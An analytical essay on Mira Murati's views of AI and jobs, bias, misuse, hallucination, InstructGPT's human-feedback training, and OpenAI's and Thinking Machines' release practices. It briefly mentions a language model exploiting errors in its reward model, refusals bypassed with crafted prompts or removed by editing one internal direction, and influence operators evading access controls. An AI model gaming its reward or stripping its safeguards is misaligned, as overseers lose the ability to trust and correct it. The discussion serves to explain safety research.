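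For employment, the number of supervisors the work needs matters more than whether one supervisor and a machine still count as a person with an assistant, which is partly a question of definition. In *GPT 3*, Branwen thought that programmers needn't worry yet, because neural networks would be "a complement until they are so good they are a substitute".

### Murati's later view

By 2024 Murati no longer said that creative jobs were safe. In a conversation at Dartmouth's engineering school that June, she said that some of them might go away, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place", if the work they produced wasn't very good. She also repeated her older view that AI would be a tool for expanding creativity. Her remark about jobs angered many artists and writers. In her 2022 essay she had promised that AI would relieve designers of their most rote tasks, which helps explain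 the anger, because those tasks make up the job for many people, especially beginners. Her change of position was less sudden than it seemed, since the Codex paper she co-authored in 2021 had already said that better tools might displace some programmers.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which Murati's company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, defends the human role on different grounds. It argues that a chef working on a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display uses knowledge that is local, constantly changing and hard to write down. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning, and the company applies it to AI that a few laboratories train for everyone. It concedes that machines don't need people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is easy to state and no knowledge is hidden, but says that in other fields AI needs people who keep learning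 from their work.

This is a better argument than the one about rote work, because it doesn't depend on machines being uninventive. The essay also argues that creativity and diversity suffer if everyone uses one model with one character, so organisations should be able to train their own. The experiments on diversity give some reason to worry about this, but they mostly compared people using AI with people working without it. They don't show that many customised models would restore the variety. OpenAI also sells the means of customising models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

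The proposed remedy may also weaken the case for keeping people. A restaurant that continually trains a model on its chef's knowledge comes to depend less on the chef. Thinking Machines holds that people keep generating new knowledge as they work, so AI has to keep working with them rather than replace them. But if the model plans the menus and tracks which dishes come back uneaten, it gets much of the feedback the chef used to learn from. The essay accepts that "what a machine does reliably on its own, it should do", and calls for AI to earn the right to act on people's behalf. It doesn't explain what would stop those tasks from eventually including most of the chef's work.

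## The risks the essay names, and how OpenAI released its models

Murati is less confident about the models' safety than about designers' jobs. In *Language & Coding Creativity* she names three risks: biased output, misuse, and answers the model lacks the knowledge to support. She describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's retrained version of GPT-3, as "more honest and harmless".

### Bias

Murati illustrates bias with a health-care provider whose model learned from one group of patients. The model may serve others badly because training reduces the average error over all the examples. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients in the data belong to one group. A model that is right about all of them and wrong about everyone else is still 95 percent accurate, so correcting the remaining errors would lower the average error only slightly. The provider won't notice the problem unless it measures accuracy separately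 for each group.

Murati blames "holes and missing pieces" in a model's experience, which suggests that more varied data would help. But a model can also learn prejudice from plentiful text, and more text of the same kind would not correct it. For the Codex paper, which Murati co-authored, researchers prompted GPT-3 and Codex to write about different religions. Both models used words like "terrorist" and "violent" more often about Islam than about other religions. The researchers also had Codex complete a function for classifying people by race, and several of its programs allowed only "white", "black" or "none".

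### Misuse

Murati argues that a shortage of "human talent and bandwidth" to write and distribute text has limited spam, phishing and misinformation, and that GPT models lower this barrier. Her argument and most of her examples follow the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues described writing as the bottleneck. Murati adds distribution, but a language model alone can only write text, not distribute it. If propagandists mainly lack readers or persuasive arguments, making text easier to produce helps them less than she suggests.

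Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in a news story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps these operations produce more text and translate it better. But he said it doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting that text in front of people in a credible way.

OpenAI's recent investigations mostly support him. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. Most of the posts got few views. Filling the think tank's website didn't require AI, since 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked had been copied from elsewhere on the internet.

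In October 2026 OpenAI reported two more operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In one, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. The Russians used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But they mostly used it for internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI placed this operation in Category Five on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, a higher rating than that of any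 operation it had disrupted before.

The Iranian operation allows a more direct comparison because the same operators produced both articles and social media comments. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles, and one of those outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators generated the comments in batches, and hardly anyone liked or answered them. The operation therefore reached a substantial audience through its articles, which ran in outlets that already had readers.

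OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it has an interest in presenting AI's role in them as small. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion.

AI can change people's opinions in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text chats, and measured participants' agreement on a scale of 0 to 100. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment,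 AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Murati's word "bandwidth" therefore fits persuasion in conversation better than mass posting.

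But the participants had agreed to take part, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist has to find strangers willing to talk for that long. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot intends to persuade them. That gives some reason for hope about openly labelled chatbots, but covert operators won't disclose their intent. Murati's argument is probably strongest for phishing, because a fraudster with a list of email addresses already has a way to reach people.

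### Answers without knowledge

Murati says language models share with many people "the inability to admit a lack of knowledge". Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. A model that predicts the next token can always produce a continuation, whether or not its training text contained the answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages. In the first, a model learns to produce plausible text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't tell it from the 364 other dates that look just as plausible. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will sometimes produce false ones.

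The second stage is testing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining, and developers who select models for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests. If a wrong answer cost three points, for instance, guessing would pay only when the model had more than a 75 percent chance of being right:

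expected score = p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p > 0.75

Human judges can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. One test that gives partial credit for uncertainty still ranks "I don't know" below a fair answer with small fabrications.

Murati's word "inability" is a little too strong, however. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Developers may therefore be able to make false answers much rarer, but they can't expect to eliminate them.

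### Risks in the Codex paper but not in the essay

The Codex paper lists more risks than the essay does. Besides bias and misuse, it covers over-reliance on the model, insecure code, effects on employment, energy use and copyright. Murati mentions economic effects only as benefits and omits insecure code, energy use and copyright. These risks are relevant because Codex is one of the essay's main examples, though an essay for general readers can't cover everything.

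The researchers tested security by asking Codex to create encryption keys. In a significant fraction of cases it used settings that experts agree are unsafe, and larger models were not clearly better. In another test, they began the prompt with three sample programs containing subtle bugs, and Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct samples. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Murati expects larger models to come closer to human performance, but this gap grew with the size of the model.

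On copyright, the researchers cited an earlier argument that training on public code is fair use, and reported that fewer than 0.1 percent of Codex's outputs appeared to match code from its training data. Murati asks where the boundary lies between "the creator and the code", but she doesn't ask whether the programmers who wrote the training data have any claim on Codex's output.

The paper's assessment of hacking dates from when the models were weak. Codex was worse than basic scanning tools at finding security flaws and gave malware authors no material help, though the researchers correctly expected more capable models to excel at finding some kinds of flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Murati's present company, Thinking Machines, cites that report in *A Safe Path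 to Open Weights*, published that summer. Her essay never mentions hacking, but hacking is now her company's main example of how people could misuse a model.

### InstructGPT, step by step

Murati's remedy is to train models with "humans in the loop". Her source is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues retrained GPT-3 in three steps because it had learned to continue web pages rather than to help people.

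First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The data set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

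P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. With a two-point difference, it is 88 percent.

Third, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning. People had left the loop by this point, because the reward model stood in for them. The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model trained hard enough against it would learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the model produced in the first step:

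reward = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary next-word training, which reversed most of the drop in scores that the new training had caused on standard language tests.

The contractors chose the largest InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times bigger. The reinforcement learning used less than 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3 had.

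Murati's claim that the models became "more honest" needs some qualification. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether a model's statements were true, because they say they can't measure honesty, which would mean comparing its answers with its beliefs. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, however, they call the improvement small, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

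InstructGPT could express uncertainty, but not always when it was appropriate. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it discussed what "some experts" believe. The researchers suspected that it hedged too much because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

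InstructGPT gave fewer false answers than GPT-3, but the claim that it was "more harmless" is harder to defend. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues considered its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. It also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias.

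Murati also calls InstructGPT a milestone towards systems "that do what humans want". The researchers said they had trained it on the preferences of particular people, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors who supplied preferences were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

Developers have since trained models to refuse many harmful requests, which InstructGPT's makers had left for later work, and have written documents setting out how their models should behave. Murati was optimistic about human feedback in an interview with Martin Casado, published by his venture capital firm, a16z, after the release of ChatGPT. "Maybe that is all we need if we push this hard," she said. Her company is now less hopeful about refusals, noting that researchers have bypassed them with specially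 written prompts and removed them by altering a single direction in a model's internal state.

### How OpenAI widened access

The Codex paper also recommended measures that don't depend on a model's behaviour, such as reviewing users, restricting what they may do and monitoring them. OpenAI was already using these measures, and had been releasing its models in stages for three years when Murati's essay appeared.

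In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only its smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who downloaded a version could keep and alter it, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it.

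OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers. In June 2020 it opened a private beta of an API, an interface through which customers' programs send prompts to a model and receive its answers. OpenAI chose the customers from a waitlist and could cut off anyone who broke its rules. It dropped the waitlist in November 2021 for developers in the countries it served. Codex had entered its own private beta that August.

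In March 2022 OpenAI published what it had learned about misuse. It had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but the cases it caught also included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which it had not expected to matter so much. This is good evidence for staged release, because the company's predictions were partly wrong and it found out while it could still change its rules. It also suggests Murati was right to list spam as a risk.

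In the interview with Casado, Murati said OpenAI decided to make a product because it didn't think it could develop these systems "in a vacuum without feedback from users". She described InstructGPT as the first time safety research had become practical. Many of its training prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions through OpenAI's website, so InstructGPT, the remedy in her essay, depended on the staged release that the essay doesn't mention. By her account, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and at first wanted ChatGPT as a way to get feedback from researchers that would make GPT-4 safer.

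One objection to staged release is that it lets a private company decide who benefits from a technology and whose needs shape it. Ouyang and colleagues themselves provide evidence for this, reporting that OpenAI's employees supplied the first names for the waitlist. This tilted the group of users, and therefore the training data, towards the employees' own networks. Outsiders who can use a model only through an API also can't examine how it works. OpenAI answered in 2020 that it could widen access later but could not withdraw a published model that turned out to be harmful.

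Critics also doubt that holding a model back achieves much when others can copy it. Two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original. GPT-3 took longer to copy. Meta began sharing a model of the same size with researchers in May 2022, almost two years after the API opened. A delay that long is useful if people use it to prepare defences.

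The objection that OpenAI was under commercial pressure to widen access is harder to answer. OpenAI earned money from the API, and in September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Each widening of access brought in more customers, and OpenAI itself judged whether the evidence justified the change. The company argued that this income paid for its research, which may well be true, but it still wasn't a neutral judge of when to move to the next stage of release.

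OpenAI's control of access let it eventually ban both the Russian and Iranian influence operators, which it could not have done if they had been running a downloaded model. But it didn't keep them out to begin with. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, yet the Russian operators got in by disguising their location. The Iranian operators' articles appeared from July 2025 until October 2026.

### A staged path to open weights

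Thinking Machines faces this problem because it publishes its models' weights, or parameters. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it argues that open models keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories and let outsiders inspect the choices made in training, but it accepts that publication can't be undone. It proposes treating open weights as the possible last stage of a release. A company might first give selected defenders access through an API so that they can repair their systems, then offer the public monitored access. It could also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers, a service Thinking Machines sells as Tinker. At each stage, the company should choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

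Before releasing its model Inkling, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same. These versions gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what other open models give. This test is much more demanding than checking whether the published model refuses, and it addresses the weakness that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT.

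The company is also interested in filtering documents that contain dangerous knowledge out of the training text. Much of biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model may be unable to work out without those documents. Early results are promising, but a model that reasons well might reconstruct what is missing.

Thinking Machines released Inkling because the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of models people could already download. That standard works only for a developer behind the leaders. The company concedes that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop.
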